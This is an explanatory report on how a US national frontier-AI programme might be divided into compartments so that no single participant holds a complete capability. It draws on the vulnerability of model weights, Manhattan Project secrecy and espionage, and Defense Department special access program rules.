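# Compartmentalizing frontier AI development so that no single participant holds a complete capability

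## What would be divided, and why model weights make it hard

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each participant knows or holds only part of it. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War and spread the work over Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and other sites. Since 2024 a number of people in and around the US government have proposed a national effort on the same scale to build very powerful AI. The managers of such an effort would have to decide whether to divide its secrets too. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day) differs from a bomb, and most of the difficulty in dividing it comes from its weights. These are the learned numbers that, run with the right code, are the trained model.

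Some of the vocabulary comes from classified work. A compartment is a body of information that only people on its access list may see, whatever general clearance they hold. An engineer with a top-secret clearance who prepares training data cannot see the network design unless she is also on the access list for the design. Access lists follow need-to-know, the rule that people receive only the information their own task requires. A performer is a company, laboratory or team paid to do one part of the programme. The integrator is the party that joins the performers' parts into a working system. This role is awkward for compartmentalization because joining the parts usually means seeing them.

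No single participant should hold a complete capability, meaning everything needed to run or rebuild a frontier model without further help from the programme. Either ability is enough. Someone who can run a stolen model has a complete capability even if they could never build another, as does someone who has never touched the finished model but knows how to make one and has the data, money and chips.

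### From raw data to a working model

Data, algorithms and computing hardware come first, and separate groups can prepare them. One group collects text, code and images, filters out junk and duplicates, sets the proportions, and hands on the dataset. A second designs the algorithms, meaning the arrangement of calculations inside the network and the recipe for training it. Its members run many small experiments and hand on code and settings, but a good deal of their know-how stays in their heads. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper to build. A third group connects thousands of specialised chips to work as one machine.

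None of these groups needs to know much about the others' work, and firms already buy some of it from outside. A company doing the data work may also have other customers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a congressional investigation that raised concerns about American data-labelling companies supplying training data to Chinese developers.

Pretraining combines the three inputs. The weights start as more or less random numbers. The cluster takes a batch of data, the model predicts the next fragment of each text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this process an enormous number of times. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is already a working model. The stage produces a file of weights called the base model.

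Post-training changes the numbers in that file but not its size. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Even a short period of post-training can improve a model a lot. The French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026 and the final weights on October 29. Three weeks of extra training between the two releases raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, identifies the extra training as reinforcement learning and reports one gain, from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which the model types commands into a terminal until it finishes a task.

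To deploy a model, the operator copies its weights onto servers and adds code that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Users of a closed model see only the answers.

Until pretraining, each group in this sequence passes on only a part, such as a dataset, some code or a cluster, but every later handover includes the entire model. A contractor hired only to improve the model's coding would ordinarily need the base weights, which contain what the data, methods and computing jointly produced. In a commercial example reported by Yeni Şafak, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship proprietary model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. Anysphere therefore didn't have to do the pretraining that produced that base. A programme that divides its work by stage gets real separation before pretraining but very little afterwards, unless it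 also does something about the weights themselves.

### A bomb part and a weights file

If a worker at wartime Oak Ridge had stolen a few grams of enriched uranium, he would have had only that material, not a weapon design, and the plant's stock would have been short by the amount he took. But someone who copies a model's weights file has the product, and the original remains in place.

A finished bomb is also a complete product that could be stolen, so the contrast with model weights is not simply one between a part and a whole. But a thief can copy weights without removing them, which makes the theft harder to notice than that of a bomb. Los Alamos also had no finished bomb to steal until late in the project, while a usable model exists from the first good checkpoint onward, on the training cluster, with the post-training team and on every group of servers that answers requests.

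The file is also small. Mistral describes Large 4 as a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. Compression makes the file smaller still. Lautier gives about 610 gigabytes for a version that uses roughly four bits per number, and mentions unofficial versions as small as 233 gigabytes, though nobody has published a measurement of how much quality those lose. Laboratories with closed models seldom publish their sizes, and some of those models may be several times larger, but even a model ten times the size would fit on a small box of drives.

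The thief still needs computing hardware, among other things. news.at's German-language article *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics processors, and Lautier puts the minimum for the compressed version at four recent Nvidia data-centre chips. Lautier also reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, so the thief needs roughly a thousandth as many. Serving millions of users would take far more, but a thief with one purpose may not need to do that. The model's design also reduces the computation needed. Only four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one shared one, work at each step, so about 52 billion of the trillion parameters are active at a time, although all of them must sit in memory.

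Running a stolen model also requires serving code and skill. Mistral published its weights with documentation so that other people could run them. A file stolen from a closed laboratory would come without documentation, and the thief would have to reconstruct the network's layout, the scheme that turns text into numbers, and the tools that make the model useful. Competent engineers could probably do much of this from the file and published research, but it would take real effort. Keeping serving code apart from the weights therefore gives a programme some protection, though the benefit is modest compared with the harm of losing the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Theft causes the same loss of control, but only the thief benefits.

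### Completion cost

A participant who holds half the parts may be nine-tenths of the way to a complete capability or hardly on the way at all, so counting parts does not show how close they are. A better measure is the completion cost, which is what the participant would have to spend to obtain or rebuild the remaining parts, as a share of the original cost.

completion cost = cheapest route from the parts held to a complete capability ÷ what the programme originally spent

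This example uses invented figures. A programme spends $1,000 million: $100 million on data, $200 million on working out the methods, $600 million on pretraining and $100 million on post-training. The hardware and engineers needed to run the finished model cost another $5 million, which the first four rows below leave out.

| What the participant holds | What remains to pay for | Completion cost |
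|---|---|---|
| The data | Methods, pretraining, post-training: $900 million | 90% |
| The methods | Data, pretraining, post-training: $800 million | 80% |
| The data and the methods | Pretraining, post-training: $700 million | 70% |
| The base weights | Post-training: $100 million | 10% |
| The finished weights | Hardware and engineers: $5 million | 0.5% |

The drop from the third row to the fourth shows the central problem with compartmentalization. Dividing data from methods keeps every participant at 70 percent or above, even if the two teams collude, but a single copy of the base weights removes that protection.

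The measure depends on the attacker and the date. A state that already owns a large data centre pays less for the missing pretraining than a criminal group does, and someone who knows which methods worked need not pay again for the experiments that failed. The share can also mislead, since 10 percent of a billion dollars is out of reach for a disgruntled employee but a minor budget line for a major power. The measure also depends on whether the attacker wants to run the model or rebuild it. Someone with the finished weights can run the model for half of one percent, but may be hardly any closer to building its successor.

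### Proposals for a national project

The idea of a government takeover of frontier AI reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defines as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The Commission recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would give the project's supplies defence priority. The recommendation does not include the Manhattan Project's security rules, such as compartments, access lists and secrecy.

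*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses on security and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. It leaves open whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or contract with them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the most centralized version, a single project under direct government control, without taking a view on its merits. It notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept certain contracts, might produce much the same result without formal nationalization, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

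In 2026 the argument moved to ownership. In June, President Trump spoke favourably of the government taking a partial stake in AI companies, a position he shared with Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Days later, Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing such calls as a reaction that recurs with every communications revolution. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but on December 1 Lau, Frame and colleagues judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the form of any effort on AI was still unclear. Government ownership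 would not necessarily compartmentalize development, since a government could buy half of a laboratory without changing who has access to which files.

Some writers reject the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison is steering AI policy off course, and Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the entire bomb project. Government control matters for compartmentalization because the army could divide the bomb's secrets from early on, before anyone had all of them. An AI programme starting now would begin with several private companies that already have a complete capability and whose staff already know a great deal about how to build the next one.

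The Commission's list also doesn't specify whether the programme would run at a central site or through outside contractors. A central site has one employer and one security perimeter, and its compartments are internal divisions. The contractor model follows the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, whose programme managers pay contractors to do the work on their own premises. Each contractor sees little beyond its own contract, which divides knowledge of the work to some extent without extra measures. But the programme then has as many perimeters as contractors, each as good as that contractor's own security, and every handover crosses a company boundary.

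The Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science programme launched in November 2025, has the second shape. It is a poor model for dividing a frontier system because its projects, which range from nuclear energy to new materials, are not components of one trained model that must eventually be put together. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, with 342 institutions taking part, 157 of them companies. Officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

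### Theft, misuse and spying

People who want to compartmentalize AI development tend to have one of three worries, and the remedies pull in different directions.

The first is theft of the model. Harris and Harris relay claims from laboratory insiders that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and themselves consider all the American frontier laboratories "almost certainly" penetrated by China. The insiders are unnamed and outsiders cannot check their claims. Wiblin, writing after the 2026 elections in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says only that such theft is entirely possible. Theft is a concern even if it has not happened yet. Preventing it depends on how many copies of the weights exist, where they are and how anything leaves those places. Keeping the training recipe secret does little to protect against a thief who takes the weights.

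Hastings-Woodhouse lists misuse by participants as a separate risk, since a model's developers might turn it to their own ends while it is still in internal use. Someone with authorised access does not need to steal a copy, and that person may be the head of the project. Limiting what people know does little to prevent this kind of misuse. An arrangement under which nobody can train, alter or run the model alone helps, and it would work even if everyone involved knew everything. Harris and Harris want something analogous to the nuclear chain of command so that nobody can act alone.

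The remaining worry is that a researcher who is a spy can take no files and still remember the insights that make the next model cheaper to build. Need-to-know was designed for this case. It keeps each person's knowledge narrow enough that the cost of rebuilding the capability stays high after any one of them talks.

A division that serves one of these aims can undermine another. Keeping every copy of the weights in one vault under a few custodians is a sensible way to prevent theft, but it gives those custodians power they could misuse. Spreading the work across many participants limits what one spy can learn. If those participants need the weights to do their jobs, however, the weights can be stolen from more places.

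## How the Manhattan Project divided its secrets, and what leaked

The Manhattan Project is the main precedent for limiting what any one spy can learn. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of it in late summer 1942, made need-to-know its governing rule. Many of the people making the bomb did not know it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Several senior scientists and officials knew most of the project, so the museum's description of Groves as the only person who knew about all of it is probably a little strong.

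Groves worried about fragments of information as well as whole documents. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that intelligence services learn a great deal by fitting together scraps of published information. A blog reprinted the passage under the title *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

### What workers knew at each site

The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive form, from natural uranium, which contains about 0.7 percent of it. Hanford, in Washington State, ran reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, the other possible explosive. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was the integrator, where the bombs were designed and assembled. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in 1945, gives secrecy and safety as the overriding reasons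 for choosing such an isolated place. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). All of them, including construction workers, had to sign a pledge of silence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*.

At Oak Ridge, how much people knew depended on their rank. Richard Feynman, a young Los Alamos physicist who later visited the plants, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how powerful the bomb would be or how it worked. The people under them, he says, had no idea what they were doing. Bill Wilcox, a chemist who joined in 1943, worked with uranium every day, but he and his colleagues had to call it by the codename "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the introduction to the National Museum of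 Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. At Hanford, managers from du Pont, the chemical company in charge of construction, told most of the tens of thousands of builders little more than that the job mattered to the war.

At Los Alamos, the scientists learned the purpose of the work when they arrived, but most of the army officers who ran the town around the laboratory and many of the technicians did not.

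Groves also controlled what passed between sites. In June 1943 Los Alamos got permission to exchange information with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists had built the first reactor. Only named representatives could take part, and they could discuss the chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties of the materials. They could also discuss when small experimental amounts would be available, but not the design of weapons or production reactors. Only three people at Los Alamos received estimates of when the plants would deliver material in quantity. Outside agencies that supplied reports on guns and explosives did not know the Los Alamos laboratory existed. Its staff wrote to them from blind addresses and gave out a Denver telephone number.

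### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Groves originally meant to divide Los Alamos internally like the rest of the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on free discussion among the scientists and in exchange accepted tight controls on anything leaving the site.

The work gave him a good argument. Testing a complete bomb would use up at least one bomb's worth of material, and in 1943 the plants were about two years from producing that much. The laboratory therefore had to design and test the components separately and rely on theory to predict how they would behave together. New measurements of how neutrons behaved in uranium changed the calculated size of the core, which changed what the gun designers and metallurgists had to make. A metallurgist who knew only her own specification would not have known when it was out of date.

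The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules on access to information that Oppenheimer had settled by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if doing so would make them more effective or make secrecy easier to keep. Group leaders could give their people access to particular information, and division leaders could grant general access to anyone with a clearance. The library kept a list of who could see what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the work as a whole.

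Groves complained that people at the colloquium discussed the overall project too much. Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientific staff but not others, such as technicians. Hundreds of people could attend, and Ben Diven, a physicist who did, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted on everything being open for discussion there. Speakers avoided some militarily sensitive subjects and sometimes left out the numbers, but someone who attended regularly would still have had a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress.

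Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at Chicago or Oak Ridge and of production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed the schedules. Los Alamos was thus one large compartment for the bomb's design, with a strong wall around it. AI Frontiers says that the working groups at Los Alamos were separated and that staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. That description is hard to reconcile with the colloquium and the library rules, and it fits Oak Ridge much better.

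### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist, worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, one of Oak Ridge's methods for separating uranium, before he came to Los Alamos with the nineteen-member British mission. The laboratory placed the mission's scientists in existing groups across nearly all its divisions. Fuchs joined the theoretical division and worked on the calculations for implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. According to the Department of Energy, he gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of atomic weapons. Separating production from design did little to limit what he knew, because the project had assigned him to work on both.

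Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, worked on experiments to measure implosion and passed on data about implosion and other parts of the design. His material supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs supplied, and neither man knew the other was spying. The confirmation mattered because a foreign service that receives a single stolen design has to consider whether it is a plant or a mistake.

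David Greenglass, an army sergeant and machinist, had much narrower access. He worked in a shop that made moulds for the shaped explosives used in implosion, and he passed sketches of the moulds and some description of the bomb through the spy ring of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. As a technician, he was not part of the colloquium. Physicists who had worked on the bomb later called his drawings crude. Compartments seem to have worked in his case, in that he gave away roughly what a machinist could see and overhear, although his lack of training must also have limited what he understood.

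These cases support the view that the worst losses came from Los Alamos, where the parts of the project were brought together, but they don't show that open discussion caused all of them. Fuchs needed much of the implosion design to do his job, so a strict need-to-know rule would still have given him access to much of what he stole. Hall is a better example of the risk of openness, because he was a junior experimenter who could have done his measurements while knowing less about the design. Los Alamos was also the obvious place for a spy because the design was there.

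Other sites had spies too. George Koval, who worked for Soviet military intelligence, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. His job took him into many buildings whose staff could not visit one another. Historians disagree about how much his reports helped the Soviets. A list of compartments should also name the people whose duties cross them, such as safety monitors, auditors and maintenance crews.

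The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and based it closely on the stolen plutonium design. It had had the essentials of that design since 1945, but spent much of the time in between finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants. The theft reduced the cost of completing a bomb, but the remaining industrial work was still very expensive.

### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

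The best-known account of compartmentalization causing danger comes from Feynman. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not solve the problem. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit Oak Ridge to see the problem himself. The army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him visit.

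Segrè saw workers at the plant wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said they did. They were astonished when he asked whether it might explode.

The army had considered the danger, but it knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. That figure applied to metal. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a far smaller amount in solution can sustain a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos understood this, but the people responsible for safety at Oak Ridge had received the number without the physics behind it.

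Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and one, under Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room there, and Feynman found another lot that Segrè had missed on the other side of the wall. Workers in each room could have kept to a limit on their own boxes and still built up a dangerous amount between them, because neutrons would pass through the wall.

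The remedies were simple, such as adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman refused because he thought people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood them. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he told the colonel that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety without that explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plants.

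Feynman told this story some thirty years later, and he was an entertainer. The conversation with the colonel and the exact position of the boxes depend on his memory, but the circumstances are better established. Los Alamos needed to know how the production plants tested their material, and even Oppenheimer didn't get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November 1943. In 1945 K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, began a study of how much enriched uranium could safely be brought together, and the study's experiments continued at Los Alamos the following year.

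Later measurements also support Feynman's physics. He put the dangerous amount in water at perhaps a hundredth of the amount for dry material, and the measured figures are a little under one kilogram of uranium-235 in water and about fifty for a bare metal sphere. He exaggerated in saying the plant would have blown up, because a reaction in a tank of solution produces a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, but not an explosion anything like a bomb's. Oak Ridge had such an accident in 1958, when enriched uranium solution collected in a drum and irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

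### The dispute over delay

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American uranium work, thought secrecy was slowing the bomb. He made his case in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who had run the research before the army took over. Szilard complains that from the autumn of 1940 the authorities barred groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium, and the two sides had too little contact. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but did not realise that a bomb made from separated uranium-235 would weigh little. British physicists who were free to discuss both subjects did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

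This is his strongest example, and it dates from before Groves took command. But it has another possible explanation. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Fermi in 1941, he found Fermi uninterested in bombs and intent on getting a reactor to work. It is unclear whether more contact with Urey would have changed Fermi's mind.

Szilard also argued more generally that nobody can tell in advance who will invent a better method, so the only safe course is to give the basic facts to many capable people. He considered both of the main separation methods at Oak Ridge clumsy and thought it more likely than not that better-informed scientists would already have replaced them. He admitted that he could not name the missing inventions, but he suggested that his claim would be tested if German physicists turned out to have a vastly superior method, as he thought they might. The Germans had no such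 method, and gaseous diffusion, to which Szilard gave no better than even odds, worked and remained the main American method for decades.

Szilard's notes also say that the project lost four months by choosing an unsuitable engineering firm and five by moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. These complaints are about who made decisions. Szilard believed that officials ignored the scientists who understood the problems, which can happen with or without compartments.

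Two of Szilard's other examples do concern divided knowledge. In the first, du Pont's engineers would send the Chicago scientists an isolated question, such as how far apart reactors should stand. The scientists couldn't see the practical consequences of their answer, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions and said ten miles. Szilard thought they would have suggested a compromise that saved men, materials and time if they had known the whole problem. In the second, Urey's group wanted to develop a process for making heavy water that they expected to use a third or a quarter of the coal that du Pont's needed. The authorities refused to let them approach another company and gave secrecy as one of the reasons.

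Groves took the opposite view in his memoir, arguing that the rule improved efficiency as well as security because it kept people at their own jobs. Neither man was neutral. In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled that James Conant, a senior science administrator, had warned him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and would resent Groves. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* quotes an argument that Szilard should be watched because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

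The managers at Los Alamos provide better evidence of delay. In the summer of 1943, they received vague and contradictory estimates of when Oak Ridge and Hanford would deliver material. The governing board concluded that it could not schedule the work and that unnecessary delays would follow. It asked for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, but Oppenheimer made a visit instead. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time was lost.

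Feynman recalled that the operators of the laboratory's IBM calculating machines, young soldiers with engineering ability, completed three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to tell them. They began working at night and inventing better procedures, and completed nine problems in the next three months, nine times the previous rate. Not all of the gain came from the explanation, because Feynman had also replaced a distracted supervisor and the group had learned to run several problems at once. Still, the operators could hardly have improved the procedures without knowing their purpose.

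### Which conditions carry over to AI

Building the bomb took a huge amount of physical work that taught the workers very little about its design. Of nearly 129,000 people, only some hundreds could attend the colloquium. AI development has some work of this kind in chip factories and data-centre construction, and perhaps a surprising amount inside the laboratories. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. A programme could therefore deny a large part of its workforce access to the weights, as Groves kept most Oak Ridge workers from knowing about the bomb.

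Even after the bomb's design had leaked, a shortage of material made it hard to build. Advanced chips are a similar barrier to training a new model, but a weaker one, because many buyers can purchase them, whereas nobody could buy enriched uranium in 1945. Chips offer much less protection once a model's weights have leaked, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The lesson from the Oak Ridge tanks does apply. Suppose a contractor runs the training cluster without knowing that the model can break into computer networks. Its engineers might block every connection on a forbidden list but leave open a maintenance link that nobody thought to include, because they would have no reason to see it as dangerous.

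Another of Feynman's stories, from just after the war, resembles the problem with weights more closely than anything that happened to the uranium. Los Alamos kept its secret documents in a vault with armed guards, and Feynman, an amateur safecracker, could not get in. But the official who decided what to declassify had grown tired of walking there and had put copies of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed the combination, the first digits of the constant *e*, and it opened all nine. A post-training team that keeps its own copy of a checkpoint to avoid asking the custodians each time would create the same weakness.

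## Rules for running compartments: special access programs and intelligence practice

General Groves made many of his own security rules, but an American programme office that wanted to compartmentalize AI work today would have to follow an executive order and several layers of departmental rules. It would probably start by asking for a special access program (SAP), a classified programme with stricter access limits and safeguards than are normal for its classification level.

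### The legal basis

Anyone who sees classified information must already have an official finding of eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Section 4.3 of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets certain officials set tighter limits for particular information by creating a special access program (SAP). Those officials are the secretaries of defense, energy, homeland security and state, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the principal deputy of each. Unless a statute requires the SAP, the official must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the usual eligibility rules would not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small".

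The Defense Department publishes detailed rules for its special access programs, so they are the best guide to what an AI program would face. *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) assigns responsibilities, and *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out procedures. Both took effect on September 12, 2024. The *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) covers day-to-day security. It replaced a 2015 edition on January 17, 2025.

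The rules for classified computers are less settled. The 2024 documents base some of their computer-security requirements on a 1990 presidential directive. A presidential memorandum of June 12, 2026 rescinded earlier cybersecurity directives and set up a new framework, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). An office planning a classified training cluster should check these requirements before buying anything.

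Intelligence agencies have a parallel system for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which they usually divide by the source or method that produced it, such as intercepted messages or satellite images. The executive order puts the director of national intelligence in charge of SAPs that concern intelligence sources and methods. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* treats SCI, SAP information and ordinary classified information (called "collateral") as separate categories, and access to one does not give access to another. SAP rules fit AI development better because they are meant for technologies and military capabilities. A model trained on intercepted messages would probably need SCI controls as well.

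### Getting a programme approved

The Pentagon arranges its SAPs as a tree, with umbrellas at the top that contain compartments, which can contain sub-compartments. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a sponsor with new information to protect asks the department's SAP central office to open a project in a temporary holding area. Within 45 days the sponsor must submit a plan that describes the information in plain language and explains why ordinary classification is not enough. The plan also proposes a place in the tree and specifies when the special protection should end. A working group of SAP officials reviews the plan. If there is no decision within 210 days, the project goes to termination unless it has a waiver.

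The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve a new umbrella, and the deputy secretary also approves any SAP for information that is "new and novel", which could well include frontier AI methods. For a new umbrella, the central office must also notify the congressional defence committees in writing and wait 30 days. Adding material to an existing SAP is easier, since the central office's director can approve it with the working group's agreement. An AI programme would therefore benefit from setting up a broad structure early, because a laboratory could easily produce several important methods in the time it takes to approve one new compartment.

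A drawback of a broad structure is that anyone with access to one level of the tree normally inherits access to everything below it. If the office put data, training methods and weights in three compartments under one umbrella, anyone admitted to the umbrella could see all three. The office would therefore have to give almost everyone access only at the lower levels and keep the umbrella's own list very short.

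### Who in government knows

The sponsor must also propose whether the government will acknowledge that the programme exists. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one for which the secretary of defense has decided that normal reporting to Congress would harm national security.

| Type | What outsiders may learn | Who in Congress has access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists, but not its sensitive details | Members of the defence committees and a few staff |
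| Unacknowledged | Nothing, not even that it exists | The same people |
| Waived | Nothing, not even that it exists | Each committee's chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager |

The intelligence committees have the same kind of access, but only to SAPs that the secretary or deputy secretary has designated as intelligence-related. For programmes that are not waived, each committee can have one professional staff member from each party with access to everything in the committee's jurisdiction. Members' personal staff get no access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can get access for specific projects. This is a small number of people to oversee a technical subject. If an AI programme were waived, the few legislators who knew about it might have nobody on their staff who could judge what its engineers told them.

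In the Pentagon, each SAP's oversight authority is one of four under secretaries or the head of the central office. A senior committee reviews every SAP once a year and considers whether each waived programme should stay waived. White House and National Security Council staff need approval like anyone else.

The executive order also gives SAP access to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body at the National Archives that monitors the classification system. For extraordinarily sensitive programmes, an agency can limit the office's access to the director alone. In 2017 the Air Force issued a SAP policy that did not mention the office's authority. Mark Bradley, then the office's director, called this an error, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs*. An AI programme's charter should name its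 outside overseers, so that staff do not have to look up the executive order when an overseer requests access.

### Classification guides, access lists and briefings

Once a SAP exists, its staff need to know which facts belong in it. The central office publishes a security classification guide for each umbrella, and sponsors write an annex for each SAP beneath it. A hypothetical annex on training methods might leave the use of reinforcement learning unclassified, classify the existence of a certain improvement as secret, and classify the settings that produce it as top secret. The Department of Defense reviews its guides every five years or whenever someone updates them. An AI programme would need to review its guides much more often, because another laboratory could publish the same technique at any time.

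Someone who already has access to the SAP must nominate each candidate and explain what the candidate needs to know and why; candidates cannot apply themselves. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the candidate must be a US citizen, hold a final secret or top-secret clearance, be enrolled in continuous vetting (automated checks for new problems such as arrests or debts) and have answered a security questionnaire within the past year. Security officers review the file, and a designated official then decides. People with access may have to take a polygraph test, and anyone who refuses loses access immediately. However, officials cannot normally grant or deny access based on a polygraph alone.

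Some SAPs are stricter than others. For programmes meant to be widely shared among the armed forces, officials may favour candidates who can encourage collaboration, and access to one SAP makes it easier to get into another. Neither helps a candidate get into "strategic enabler" SAPs, which protect more sensitive capabilities. An AI office might put its evaluation results in the first group and its training methods in the second.

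Sponsors can also cap the number of places, called billets, on a programme. Under the manual, security staff and the people who run the computers count towards that limit. One central database records all accesses, so an official can find out which programmes a person knows about. Otherwise, someone who joined two compartments in different years might have the complete capability without anyone noticing.

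New members sign an agreement before their briefing on what the programme is protecting and how. When they no longer need access, a security officer debriefs them, reminds them of the criminal penalties and takes back any material. The duty of secrecy continues until the government releases them from it in writing. People assigned elsewhere for more than 180 days also lose access unless they still need it there.

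People who lose access can ask for reconsideration. The Air Force ended in-person and virtual hearings for SAP appeals on January 21, 2026, and now decides appeals on paper (Federal News Network, 2026). AI researchers with other job offers may not want their careers to depend on that process.

### Facilities, contractors and closure

SCI work must take place in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF, that meets Intelligence Community Standard 705. The standard covers features such as walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. An accrediting official approves the security plan before construction and has the finished space inspected before anyone uses it. SAPs have their own accredited facilities, and the security manual sets conditions for SAP work inside an existing SCIF. Two sponsors that share a facility may need a written agreement.

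The central document for contractors is the DD 254, a form that sets the security terms of each contract. A classified addendum lists the SAPs that the company may access, and its employees may not access any others. A main contractor needs a government security officer's approval before it gives any SAP information to a subcontractor. Until then, it can talk to the candidate firm only in general terms, without naming the agency or describing the scope of the work. A company also needs written permission to use SAP information in research that it funds itself.

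At the end of a contract, the company lists all its SAP material and returns or destroys it unless the government gives written permission to keep some. To close the SAP itself, the department can archive it, which keeps the information under SAP protection and lets very few people see it, or terminate it, usually after moving the information to ordinary classification or another SAP.

### The A-12 and the September 11 attacks

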